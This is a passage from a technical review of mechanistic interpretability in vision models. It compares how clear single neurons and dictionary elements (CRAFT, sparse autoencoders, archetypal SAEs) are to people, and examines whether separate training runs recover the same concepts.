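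*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the test to 767 neurons in nine models, with more than 1,900 participants. The models ranged from 6.8 to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from about 1 million to 400 million images. Accuracy with photographs was about 80% for every model, so larger models did not have clearer neurons, even though they have more of them to devote to individual patterns. Two of the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored lower than the much older InceptionV1.

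For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task slightly harder by taking the two test photographs from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very extremes. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. The neurons that had been easiest to understand didn't reliably remain so. People could evidently recognize what activated a neuron most, but knew much less about its behavior at lower activations.

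Zimmermann and colleagues point out that their approach assumes the network represents patterns with single neurons. Scores above chance suggest that this is at least partly true, but other directions could still be clearer.

### Neurons against CRAFT's directions

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, used the same kind of task to compare neurons with dictionary elements directly. They studied 80 neurons in a ResNet50 and 80 in VGG16, an older convolutional network. The ResNet50 neurons came from 43 layers and were largely those that Zimmermann and colleagues had tested. For each neuron, they found a corresponding dictionary element:

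1. Collect the 300 ImageNet validation images that activate the neuron most.
2. Use CRAFT to factor the layer's activations for these images into a dictionary with ten elements.
3. Select the element that most often has the largest coefficient in these images.

They considered two other ways to select a dictionary element. A random choice could return an element that had captured only noise. Choosing the element with the most influence on the output would favor the dictionary, because the neurons were not selected for their influence.

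The researchers recruited 481 people online and analyzed the answers of the 392 who passed the attention checks. Each participant completed 40 trials on either neurons or dictionary elements, and each trial showed nine strongly and nine weakly activating photographs.

The first experiment had a weakness that also affects the earlier studies. If all the weakly activating photographs show monkeys and so does one of the two test photographs, a participant can choose the other one without knowing what activates the neuron. In the next two experiments, the researchers tried to match the classes of the weakly and strongly activating photographs, so that recognizing the class would not be enough. Where they couldn't find enough photographs of the same classes, they used broader categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy.

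| Experiment | Dictionary elements | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, no control for class | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| ResNet50, with control | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| VGG16, with control | 81.5% | 77.1% |

Dictionary elements did better every time. The gaps look small partly because people who don't recognize the pattern still guess correctly half the time. If each participant either recognizes the pattern or guesses, an accuracy of *a* means recognition in a fraction 2*a* − 1 of the trials. The recognition rates are then 70% for dictionary elements and 52% for neurons in the controlled ResNet50 experiment, and 63% and 54% for VGG16.

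Accuracy increased toward the later layers for dictionary elements but not for neurons. This may be because late layers contain more complex patterns spread over many neurons. The class-matching control matters most in late layers, where neurons and dictionary elements often respond to particular classes. In *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), an earlier version of the study, accuracy on neurons in the last block of the ResNet50 dropped considerably with this control. Some of the apparent clarity of late neurons may therefore have come from recognizing classes.

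The control worked only in part because many trials matched photographs only by broad category, which can still leave visible differences between the two groups. In the 2024 version, the advantage of dictionary elements did not differ significantly between the ResNet50 experiments with and without the control, so the increase from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points is weak evidence that the control revealed a larger advantage.

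The 2024 version also tested whether synthetic images help when shown alongside photographs, by replacing four of the nine photographs in each group with synthetic images. Participants did significantly worse than with photographs alone, and worst on neurons in the deepest layers.

### How the choice of basis changes the comparison of networks

Comparing networks using only their neurons can hide a difference in how easy they are to understand. VGG16 and ResNet50 have similar accuracies with neurons, 77.1% and 76.2%, but with dictionary elements ResNet50 reaches 85.1% and VGG16 81.5%.

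Colin and colleagues explain this by how closely each network's patterns align with its neurons. They measured the sparsity of the dictionary elements (the columns of D, not the code Z), which is higher when an element depends on only a few neurons. Sparsity averaged 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. A single neuron fully captures a direction that lies exactly along its axis, but a direction spread over many neurons is hard to see in any of them. ResNet50's lower alignment would explain why it gains more from a dictionary.

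From this, Colin and colleagues infer that ResNet50 may have more superposition. The evidence for this is thin, because the sparsity measure depends on how far the dictionary elements lie from the neuron axes, not on how many patterns the layer contains. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent exactly two patterns, with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The sparsity measure would be low because both patterns are spread evenly over the neurons, but there would be no superposition, because there are no more patterns than neurons.

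The difference between 0.40 and 0.45 is also small, and the networks' layers have different numbers of neurons, which might affect the measure. Two networks are too few to tell whether alignment explains the reversal. The abstract of the 2026 paper describes ResNet50's representations only as "potentially more superposed".

Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that newer models are no easier to understand may need rechecking for the same reason. Their experiment compared neurons only, so it can't show whether the newer models have clearer dictionary elements.

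### Effects on the network's decisions

Colin and colleagues also ablated each neuron and dictionary element in turn and measured the drop in the class score. They averaged this drop over the 300 photographs that most activated the neuron or element.

There was no significant difference between neurons and dictionary elements on ResNet50, while dictionary elements had a small advantage on VGG16. The abstract of the 2024 version made a stronger claim, that features from the dictionaries "contribute more to the model's decision", based on an analysis of ResNet50 alone. The 2026 abstract omits this claim.

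Even the advantage on VGG16 is hard to interpret. A neuron is one of hundreds or thousands in its layer, whereas the chosen dictionary element is one of only ten that together approximate the layer's activations. Removing the element therefore usually eliminates much more activation than silencing the neuron. This alone should produce a larger effect on the class score, so it is somewhat surprising that there was no significant difference on ResNet50.

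A fairer test would compare ablations that remove equal amounts of activation, or count how many neurons and how many dictionary elements must be removed to change the prediction. The results so far suggest that the dictionary's clearer patterns are at least as relevant to the decision as single neurons, but not that they are more relevant.

### What a dictionary of ten elements can show

Colin and colleagues learned each dictionary from the 300 photographs that most activated one neuron. Each dictionary has ten elements for a layer of at least 64 neurons, so all are undercomplete. The study supports using directions other than the neuron axes, but it did not test an overcomplete dictionary of a whole layer, such as a sparse autoencoder would learn.

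The comparison may also favor or disfavor dictionaries for reasons mostly unrelated to superposition. CRAFT factors the activations of the whole layer, not just those of the selected neuron. Suppose a neuron responds to striped fabric, and most of its 300 photographs also show people. The element that is most often strongest might then represent faces. Because people recognize faces easily, the element would be clearer than the neuron, even though it isn't one of the patterns mixed together in the neuron.

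The way of choosing the element also mattered. The 2024 version describes an alternative rule, which chose the element that was most often strongest across 2,900 images instead of 300. When the researchers ran the experiment with these elements, they found no significant advantage over neurons. They preferred the first rule after further analysis, but the result means that a dictionary doesn't automatically provide clearer units, because someone still has to select good elements from it.

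Another limit is that participants matched photographs that looked alike, which Colin and colleagues call visual coherence rather than understanding. A participant might match a photograph by its overall color without being able to say what the network detects. The task also used only strongly and weakly activating photographs, so it provides little evidence about moderate activations, where people's predictions about neurons had become much worse.

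### Clusters in an early layer

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues replaced human participants with an automatic index. For each neuron or direction, they computed the average pairwise similarity of the five images that activated it most. Their main similarity measure was LPIPS, which compares two images by their activations in another trained network.

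They first checked the measure against the human answers that Zimmermann and colleagues had collected. It predicted those answers fairly well for early layers of a ResNet50, scoring up to 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but less well for later layers. They therefore limited their main comparison to an early layer with 256 neurons, in a ResNet50 trained on the tiny CIFAR-10 photographs.

Cluster centers from k-means scored higher than neurons and higher than directions from PCA, NMF and independent component analysis. A sparse autoencoder also scored higher than the neurons, but by a smaller margin than k-means. Klindt and colleagues used 256 clusters in their main comparison, as many as there were neurons, so that dictionary was not overcomplete. They also tried 128 and 512 clusters and found no effect on the score, even though the dictionary with 512 was overcomplete.

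The index may suit k-means particularly well because k-means groups images with similar activations, which in an early layer mostly means similar colors and textures. The images nearest a cluster center will therefore almost inevitably look alike. Consistent with this, the advantage over neurons was greatest when Klindt and colleagues measured similarity by average color, and smaller when they measured it by whether two images had the same label.

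Clusters were also more coherent than neurons in an untrained network with random weights. Training shifted what the images had in common from simple properties such as color toward the class of object. But because the gap in coherence between clusters and neurons appears even without training, it can't by itself be evidence that the network learned to store patterns in superposition.

A further experiment shows how a pattern can depend on a combination of neurons. Klindt and colleagues added the activations of every pair of neurons in the layer and computed the index for each sum. Most sums were less coherent than the better neuron in the pair, but a sizable fraction were more coherent. Pairing helped least when a neuron was already coherent on its own. They found similar results in recordings from macaque visual cortex, where clusters of activity were again more coherent than single cells.

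### The missing curve detectors

An average score can't show whether a dictionary finds patterns that no neuron represents. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for such patterns in the early layers of InceptionV1. The network's curve detectors, neurons that each respond to curves at a particular angle, are among the best understood in any vision network, but together they don't cover every angle.

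Gorton trained sparse autoencoders with two to eight times as many elements as neurons, so these dictionaries were overcomplete. She then showed the network artificial curves of many angles and sizes, as the earlier researchers had. Some dictionary elements closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at angles for which there was no neuron.

This is stronger evidence for learned directions than a higher coherence score. Someone who examined the neurons one by one could describe each curve detector correctly and still conclude that the layer has none for certain angles. The artificial curves also let Gorton test each element on a whole range of inputs rather than a few photographs.

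The same dictionaries split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. One neuron responds to curves at two very different angles. The three dictionary elements that contributed most to it were one detector for each angle and one for both. Gorton suspected that the combined detector was an error of the autoencoder. When she increased the sparsity penalty, the combined detector became weaker and the two single-angle detectors became stronger. This supports her suspicion, but it also means that how the dictionary splits the neuron depends on the penalty the researcher chooses.

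In another case, a neuron that prefers boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. A neuron that earlier researchers could not classify split into detectors for brightness gradients at various angles, color contrasts and more complex textures.

Gorton presents these as examples that she believes are typical, but she didn't measure how often a dictionary element is clearer than the neurons behind it. For the later layers, she trained the autoencoders on only one of InceptionV1's parallel branches of neurons, and then found that many patterns are spread over several branches. In the layer with the curve detectors, even the most concentrated pattern had only about 80% of its positive weight in the branch she had used. Her autoencoders therefore probably missed other patterns, though this doesn't invalidate the new curve detectors.

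### CLIP's neurons and the effect of dictionary size

Gorton's experiment doesn't show whether the extra elements were necessary. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, tested this on a CLIP vision transformer by training sparse autoencoders with 1 to 64 times as many elements as neurons. The smallest had as many elements as neurons, so they were not overcomplete.

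They scored each neuron and dictionary element by how similar the images that activate it are:

score = Σ rₙₘsₙₘ / Σ rₙₘ

Here sₙₘ is the similarity of images n and m according to DINOv2, and the sums cover all pairs of different images. The weight rₙₘ is the product of the two images' activations, after rescaling so that the lowest activation is 0 and the highest is 1. (The formula in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. That version couldn't give a rarely active element a high score, so the published scores evidently come from a weighted average, which is also how the paper's text describes the measure.)

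For the last layer, with up to about 20 active elements per image on average, Matryoshka autoencoders gave these results:

| Units | Highest score | Average score | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |
| As many elements as neurons | 0.82 | 0.16 | 66.8% |
| 4 times as many | 0.89 | 0.23 | 74.1% |
| 16 times as many | 0.91 | 0.19 | 77.6% |
| 64 times as many | 1.00 | 0.13 | 78.2% |

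Most of the improvement came without an overcomplete dictionary. About 90% of the elements in the smallest dictionary scored higher than the neurons. The average score peaked in a dictionary four times the size of the smallest, and at 64 times the size it was lower than in the smallest. Larger dictionaries still contained more high-scoring elements in total. Their highest score is a less useful measure because a dictionary with about 49,000 elements has many more chances to include an exceptional one.

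The best and the worst neuron both scored 0.01, which suggests that the measure barely distinguishes between neurons. This is probably because CLIP's neurons are active to some degree for almost every image, while most elements of a sparse autoencoder are usually at zero.

Suppose ten of 1,000 images show parrots, each pair of parrot images has a similarity of 0.9, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. A dictionary element that is fully active for the parrots and zero otherwise scores 0.9. A neuron that is fully active for the parrots and half active for nearly all other images scores less than 0.001, because the unrelated pairs outweigh the parrot pairs. Someone who looked only at the ten images with the highest activation would see the same parrots in both cases.

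A unit therefore scores higher if it is inactive on unrelated images. This inactivity is useful, since a half-active neuron doesn't indicate whether a picture contains a parrot. But sparse autoencoders are trained to produce zeros, so much of the difference in scores follows from their design. The difference doesn't measure how much clearer people find the images that most activate the autoencoders' units.

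Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgment. They showed people two sets of images, each made up of the 16 images that most activated one neuron or dictionary element, and asked which set looked more focused on a single thing. Seventy-one people judged 1,000 pairs of sets, with three answers per pair. The majority answer matched the score for 56% of pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.1, and for more than 90% of pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5. The researchers mixed neurons and dictionary elements from several models and didn't report how often people preferred one kind to the other.

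Dictionaries with clearer elements were also less accurate. When Pach and colleagues allowed only one active element per image, the average score rose to 0.37, but the dictionary explained only 31.3% of the variance. With 50 active elements, it explained 74.9%, and the average score fell to 0.07.

Dictionary elements can also be used to change a model's output. Pach and colleagues inserted a sparse autoencoder into LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures using CLIP's activations. They set one element at a time to a high value and asked LLaVA to describe a blank white image in one word. They then measured how similar this word was to the images that normally activate the element. The similarity rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, random pairs of images and class names average 0.185, and correct pairs average 0.283. The elements therefore influence the answer roughly as the images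 that activate them suggest. The researchers didn't run the same test on CLIP's neurons, so it is unclear whether dictionary elements give better control.

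## Whether separate runs find the same concepts

Most extraction methods involve random choices, such as the starting values of the dictionary or the order of the training data. If a second run on the same network returns different concepts, an explanation based on the first may reflect the run rather than the network. Fel, Lubana and colleagues compared two SAEs trained on the same data. The second most important concept for "rabbit" in one SAE had no close counterpart in the other, where its match had a cosine similarity of only 0.58 (an angle of about 55 degrees). Two people who explained the same model with these SAEs would therefore have listed different reasons for its answer.

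### Pairing the elements of two dictionaries

The order of the elements in a dictionary is arbitrary, so element 5 in one run may correspond to element 1,200 in another. The usual stability measure pairs the elements of two dictionaries one to one, in whichever way makes them most similar overall, and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs:

stability(D, D′) = max over π of (1/k) Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, d′π(i))

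Here π is a pairing that assigns each element i of D to a different element π(i) of D′. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every pairing. A score of 1 means the second run returned the same directions as the first. Some papers report the distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity, so lower values are better.

A simpler measure compares each element with its nearest neighbor in the other dictionary, and several elements can share a neighbor. Suppose one run finds the perpendicular directions "ears" and "paws", and another finds "ears" twice. Each element of the second run has an exact match in the first, so the average similarity is 1 even though the second run missed "paws". One-to-one pairing gives similarities of 1 and 0, so the stability is 0.5.

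An average cosine similarity of 0.5 can also arise when every pair is 60 degrees apart and no concept recurs across runs, so the average alone isn't enough to determine how many concepts are reproducible.

Even unrelated dictionaries score above zero, because the pairing selects chance similarities. For 2,000 random directions in a 768-dimensional space, the expected score is a little over 0.1. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, reports the score of two random dictionaries for comparison. It also measures whether matched elements are active in the same places, since agreement in direction and agreement in activation can differ.

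A high stability score is not evidence that the concepts are meaningful. The dictionary of single neurons is identical in every run, so its stability is 1 even though it includes polysemantic neurons.

### Different photographs and different seeds

Fel, Boutin and colleagues tested whether concepts change with the choice of photographs. They extracted concepts from separate subsets of 1,000 images of a class, paired the results, and averaged the distances over ten ImageNet classes:

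| Distance between dictionaries (lower is better) | ResNet50 | EfficientNetV2 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| NMF | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| PCA | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

PCA normally has a single solution for a given set of activations. But when two directions account for almost the same variance, a slightly different sample can rotate both of them, which may explain PCA's poor result.

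Chance similarity probably also favors k-means and NMF here. Their dictionary elements have no negative entries, so no two can point in opposite directions. Two long vectors of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, or a distance of 0.25. Real dictionary elements contain more zeros, which lowers the similarity, but NMF's distance of 0.14 is still weaker evidence that runs agree than it would be for vectors that could point anywhere. PCA directions have entries of both signs, so they don't have this advantage.

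For DINOv2, Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained each method four times on the same images, changing only the random seed. They used the 2,000-element dictionaries described earlier. This table gives similarities, so higher is better. It also lists the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions a dictionary spreads over.

| Method | Stability | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with JumpReLU | 0.54 | 128 |
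| SAE with TopK | 0.54 | 142 |
| SAE with ReLU and L1 | 0.71 | 87 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.93 | 5.4 |
| Convex NMF | 0.93 | 6.7 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.93 | 5.9 |

Fel, Lubana and colleagues take the TopK score to mean, as a first approximation, that half of the concepts return and half are new. Some concepts certainly return, because the most similar pair of concepts across two TopK dictionaries had a similarity of 0.99. The researchers saw a similar trend when they changed 5% or 10% of the dataset. The SAEs that reconstruct activations best are among the least stable, while the two NMF variants are highly stable but reconstruct activations poorly.

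SAEs trained on language models have the same problem. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 elements on Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the elements were shared across seeds. They also found SAEs with an L1 penalty more stable than TopK, which agrees with the DINOv2 results. But it isn't settled which type is more stable, since another group found TopK more consistent than standard SAEs. The results may differ because the experiments had different numbers of dead elements.

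### Why a concept may not return

A concept found in one run can be missing from another even when neither run made a mistake. Suppose a network represents color in a plane, with different hues in different directions. One SAE may describe this plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both dictionaries span the same plane, but every element of one is at least 45 degrees from every element of the other, so the stability is only 0.71.

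In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, an older language model, varying only the seed. They counted an element as recurring in another run if that run had an element whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. The average element recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but most elements recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none.

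The unstable elements were active on 0.18% of the text fragments, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable elements as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still harmed the reconstruction much less. The unstable elements also tended to respond to superficial patterns, such as particular strings of letters. Together, though, they occupied a similar region of activation space in each run, which suggests that the SAEs found the same region and divided it differently.

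Gerasimov and colleagues did not test vision models, where unstable elements might matter more. If vision models behave the same way, a concept that recurs across runs is a better basis for an explanation than one that appears once, and unstable elements may still be reproducible as groups.

The share of stable elements also depends on the training settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), after training on a billion tokens, about 64% of elements were stable with 64 active elements per input, 56% with 128, and close to zero with 256. With longer training, the share generally rose for 64 and 128 active elements but stayed near zero for 256. A stability score therefore reflects how the SAE was trained as much as the model under study.

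The same paper predicts which elements are stable from a single run, using six statistics such as how crowded the dictionary is around an element. The predictions scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions from activation frequency alone scored 0.61. This could let researchers find the reproducible elements without training many SAEs.

### Building dictionary elements from real activations

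Fel, Lubana and colleagues designed the archetypal SAE to make dictionaries more stable. They argue that an ordinary SAE is unstable because its elements can move anywhere in activation space. With the code fixed, gradient descent changes the dictionary in proportion to

ZᵀA − ZᵀZDᵀ

The term ZᵀA pulls the elements toward combinations of real activations. The term ZᵀZDᵀ depends on the current dictionary, and therefore on where the run started. Fel, Lubana and colleagues suggest that the starting dictionary's influence can dominate and move the elements away from the data.

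An archetypal SAE prevents this drift by making every element a weighted average of activations, as convex NMF does. But with one weight per image patch for each of 2,000 elements, an SAE for DINOv2 would have to learn about 500 billion weights. The researchers therefore first reduced the patches to 32,000 k-means cluster centers, or centroids, and built the dictionary from those:

Dᵀ = VC, where V ≥ 0 and each row of V sums to 1

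Each row of C is a centroid, and each row of V contains the weights for one element. (The paper writes this as D = WC, with one element per row of D.) If the centroids were fur = (2, 1, 0) and grass = (0, 1, 2), an element with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would be (1.5, 1, 0.5). No element could be twice fur minus grass, because that would require a negative weight. Training changes only V and the encoder, which works as in any other SAE.

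Centroids are themselves averages, so they leave out the most extreme activations, and the reconstruction suffers. The relaxed archetypal SAE compensates by adding a small correction to each element:

Dᵀ = VC + Λ, where each row of Λ has a length of at most δ

The limit δ sets how far an element can move from the averages. With this correction, the SAE reached a stability of 0.93 on DINOv2 and reconstructed the activations almost as well as TopK.

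Fel, Lubana and colleagues also prove a limit on how far apart two archetypal dictionaries can be when the data change slightly, but it is too loose to explain the high score. Even if the data don't change, it allows a distance of 2√k‖A‖_F, which is at least the greatest possible distance between any two dictionaries made of averages of the data. The constraint also allows more than one solution. *Archetypal Analysis++*, a paper on the older statistical method behind these SAEs, describes a good starting point as essential because the method can get stuck in poor local minima.

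### Runs that began with the same dictionary

Brzozowski and Chung (*Ablating Archetypes*, 2026) object that the archetypal SAEs agreed after training because they had started with the same dictionary. The published code sets V to the identity matrix and Λ to zero, so each dictionary element starts as the corresponding centroid, and all runs share the same centroids. The encoders start with different random weights, but the stability measure compares only the dictionaries, which are identical before training. Ordinary SAEs usually start with different random dictionaries, so the comparison favored the archetypal ones.

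Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability from stabilization. Runs are stable if they agree at the end of training, and they stabilize if they start out different and become more similar during training. Only stabilization suggests that the data determine the result. Fixing the random seed, for example, would make the runs of any SAE agree perfectly without showing anything about the network.

To test for stabilization, they trained SAEs with 4,096 elements on Pythia-160m, a small language model, and measured the average distance from each element to its nearest neighbor in the other run. They gave the archetypal SAEs random values of V and Λ but kept the centroids the same. These runs started about 0.88 apart and were about 0.35 apart after 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK runs also started far apart but ended about 0.17 apart, so the archetypal constraint seems to have slowed convergence.

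This is good evidence against the proposed explanation for the stability, though it comes from one layer of one language model. A random mixture of thousands of centroids is also an unusual starting point. A more natural test would repeat the k-means clustering with a new seed for each run and start each SAE at its own centroids. If the clusterings agreed closely, starting from centroids would be a legitimate way to make SAEs reproducible, but with 32,000 clusters they may well not agree.

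For vision, Brzozowski and Chung used the example notebook that Fel, Lubana and colleagues had published, which trains small SAEs on DINOv2's activations for photographs of rabbits. They also ran the same comparison on Pythia-160m. The distances here use one-to-one pairing:

| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | Variance explained, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia | Variance explained, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
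| TopK, random starts | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared centroids | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, started at the shared centroids | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

An ordinary TopK SAE that started from the same centroids as the archetypal SAE was more stable across runs and reconstructed the activations better. On DINOv2, the archetypal runs started with identical dictionaries but ended 0.243 apart, so the constraint kept them together less well than ordinary training did.

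So a shared start is enough to produce high stability. But the vision experiment did not include archetypal SAEs with random starts, so it can't show whether the constraint would help runs that start differently. It also covers only one class and 20 passes through the data, and its SAEs explain less than 60% of the variance, compared with about 89% in the original study. Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that the constraint might help in settings they did not try.

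Fel, Lubana and colleagues had apparently not published a reply by early December 2026. Until someone repeats the full DINOv2 experiment with independent starts, the 0.93 is weak evidence that separate runs of archetypal SAEs find the same concepts. The same doubt applies to the study of DINOv2 by Fel, Wang and colleagues, which used an archetypal SAE. Its "Elsewhere" concepts may well be real, but finding them in that dictionary doesn't show that a run from another starting point would find them too.

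### When unrelated directions look similar

Brzozowski and Chung raise a separate objection to cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two directions from the origin. If all activations lie far from the origin on the same side, any two appear to point in nearly the same direction.

Suppose the average activation is (10, 0), and two patterns shift it to (10, 1) and (10, −1). The cosine similarity of these two points is 0.98 because they share the same large average. Centering subtracts that average and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a similarity of −1.

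The effect in DINOv2 is smaller but still substantial. Centering reduced the average cosine similarity between centroids from 0.298 to about 0 in DINOv2, and from 0.362 to about 0 in Pythia-160m. Without centering, dictionaries made from these centroids would look more alike than they are, even if they contained unrelated concepts. The experiments by Brzozowski and Chung all use centered activations.

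It is unclear whether this affected the published stability scores. Fel, Lubana and colleagues state in the archetypal SAE paper that they standardized the activations, which includes centering. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the example notebook or in Overcomplete, the library the team used to train its SAEs, but the team could have standardized the data before passing them to the library.

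Centering would not remove all the similarity that arises by chance. A dictionary concentrated in a few directions is easier to match by chance, and the three methods that scored 0.93 on DINOv2 have by far the lowest stable ranks, between 5 and 7. In a six-dimensional space, 2,000 random directions are packed so densely that two unrelated dictionaries of that size would have a stability above 0.9.

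The real dictionaries span more than six dimensions. Another measure in the same paper, the effective rank, is 310 for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 372 for TopK, a much smaller difference. The chance level for each method could therefore be anywhere from modest to very high. One could find it by comparing random dictionaries that are equally concentrated. Without this baseline, the gap between 0.54 and 0.93 may overstate how many more concepts the stable methods reproduce.

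### Does NMF also owe its stability to its starting point?

The objection to archetypal SAEs can also be raised about NMF, whose result also depends on its starting dictionary. Many NMF programs can derive that dictionary from the singular value decomposition (SVD) of A, which is closely related to PCA. They keep only the positive part of each SVD direction or of its negative. This uses little or no randomness, so runs on the same activations would start with the same or nearly the same dictionary whatever their seeds.

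This objection applies less to the ResNet50 results because each run used different photographs, although the SVD would still give similar starting points if the samples were similar. PCA was much less stable than NMF in that experiment, so starting from such directions would probably not be enough to explain NMF's consistency. But taking only the positive parts might make the starting points more alike than the PCA directions themselves, so the question remains open.

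Fel, Lubana and colleagues don't say how they initialized their semi-NMF and convex NMF dictionaries for DINOv2, so the scores of 0.93 could reflect real convergence, similar starting points or chance similarity. Repeating both experiments from independent random dictionaries and recording the distance throughout training would distinguish these possibilities.

### Other ways to make runs agree

Researchers have also tried to make SAEs more consistent without giving them a common starting dictionary. In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung attribute part of the instability to the separate weights of the encoder and the dictionary, which can change in ways that leave the reconstruction nearly the same. Requiring the inner product of each dictionary element and its encoder weights to be 1 made independently trained SAEs more similar, with both ReLU and TopK.

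Gerasimov and colleagues instead combined the results of many runs. They pooled the elements of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and estimated how often each remaining element recurred. They then used the 16,384 most reproducible elements to start a new SAE and trained it briefly. This SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one, while one built from the least reproducible elements did much worse. The drawback is that several SAEs must be trained to obtain one dictionary. The brief training also made some elements less reproducible again, which suggests that directions specific to one run can still help reconstruction.

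## Whether extracted concepts match labelled concepts and human judgment

Stable elements are not always recognizable, so researchers also compare a dictionary's elements with known factors in the data or with human labels for images, or ask people what an element responds to. These methods can give different results. For example, people can easily recognize DINOv2's element for the shadows of dogs from examples, but it would probably match no label because few datasets label shadows.

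A poor score can also arise because the dictionary method failed to isolate a pattern, because the model doesn't represent the pattern, or because the labels are wrong or incomplete. A linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on the activations, helps tell these causes apart. If a probe can detect "striped belly" but no dictionary element can, the activations contain the information and the dictionary has failed to isolate it.

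### The classifier's own class directions

The final layer of an image classifier has one vector of weights for each class. These directions certainly matter to the network's answer, so Fel, Lubana and colleagues tested whether dictionaries contain them. For each class i, they found the dictionary element most similar to the class's weights vᵢ, and averaged the similarities over all c classes:

plausibility = (1/c) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(vᵢ, dⱼ)

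They tried dictionaries of 512 to 32,000 elements on three networks. The table's results for the relaxed archetypal SAE are for δ = 1, where δ is the maximum distance its dictionary elements may move from averages of real activations.

| SAE | ConvNeXt, 512 | ConvNeXt, 32,000 | ResNet50, 512 | ResNet50, 32,000 | ViT, 512 | ViT, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
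| Archetypal | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Relaxed archetypal | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On ConvNeXt with 32,000 elements, the TopK SAE scored only a little higher than random directions would (about 0.09), and adding elements did not improve its score. The relaxed archetypal SAE did much better than TopK with a large dictionary but worse with a small one.

The class directions exist in all these networks, so a low score reflects the dictionary and not the model's representation. But a low score may not be a fault. Suppose the direction for "rabbit" is an equal mix of four perpendicular elements for ears, face, fur and paws. Each element then has a cosine similarity of 1/√4 = 0.5 with the class direction, so a dictionary that separates the parts perfectly scores 0.5. A dictionary with a single "rabbit" element would score 1, even though it explains less.

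High scores are also hard to interpret. With 512 elements for 1,000 classes, hundreds of classes must share their best match with another class, yet the relaxed archetypal SAE scored 0.62 on ResNet50. Archetypal SAEs start from cluster centers, and neural collapse tends to align each class's average activations with its weights, so the centers might score well before any training. Scoring the centers, or a TopK SAE that started from them, would show how much the archetypal constraint contributes.

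### Separating the objects in a collage

For a second benchmark, Fel, Lubana and colleagues made images with known contents. They used Midjourney, an image generator, to create 12 sets of 9 to 20 objects, such as gems, birds or watches. They assembled collages of four objects from the same set, 2,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. Each dictionary had as many elements as the set had objects, and its input was one vector of pooled activations per collage.

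Ideally, each object would have an element that is active only when the object is present. The accuracy for object j is

max over i and λ of P((zᵢ > λ) = yⱼ)

where yⱼ is 1 if the collage contains the object and 0 otherwise. In other words, one picks the element i and threshold λ that predict the object's presence best. The table shows the average accuracy over the 12 sets.

| Method | DINOv2 | ResNet50 |
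|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| PCA | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| TopK SAE | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Archetypal SAE | 0.95 | 0.96 |

These accuracies look high partly because most objects are absent from any one collage. Always predicting "absent" gives an accuracy of 5/9 ≈ 56% with 9 objects and 80% with 20. The TopK SAE's 0.81 may therefore be only modestly better than recovering no objects, which makes the archetypal SAE's 0.95 more impressive.

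All the methods used the same activations, so the weaker ones failed because of how they learn dictionaries. But the test conditions were very unlike those in which people use SAEs. The dictionaries had 9 to 20 elements, far fewer than the layer has dimensions, and were trained on 2,000 vectors, compared with 250 million patches in the main DINOv2 experiment. The collages show that archetypal SAEs can separate mixed objects when the number of objects is known, but they do not test overcomplete dictionaries.

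### Matching elements to birds and household objects

Photographs are a harder test than collages, and their labels cover more kinds of concept. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used the 312 attributes labeled in the CUB bird photographs, such as leg color and belly pattern, and the 80 kinds of object labeled in COCO. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with 128 to 4,096 elements on CLIP and DINOv2 vectors, one per image.

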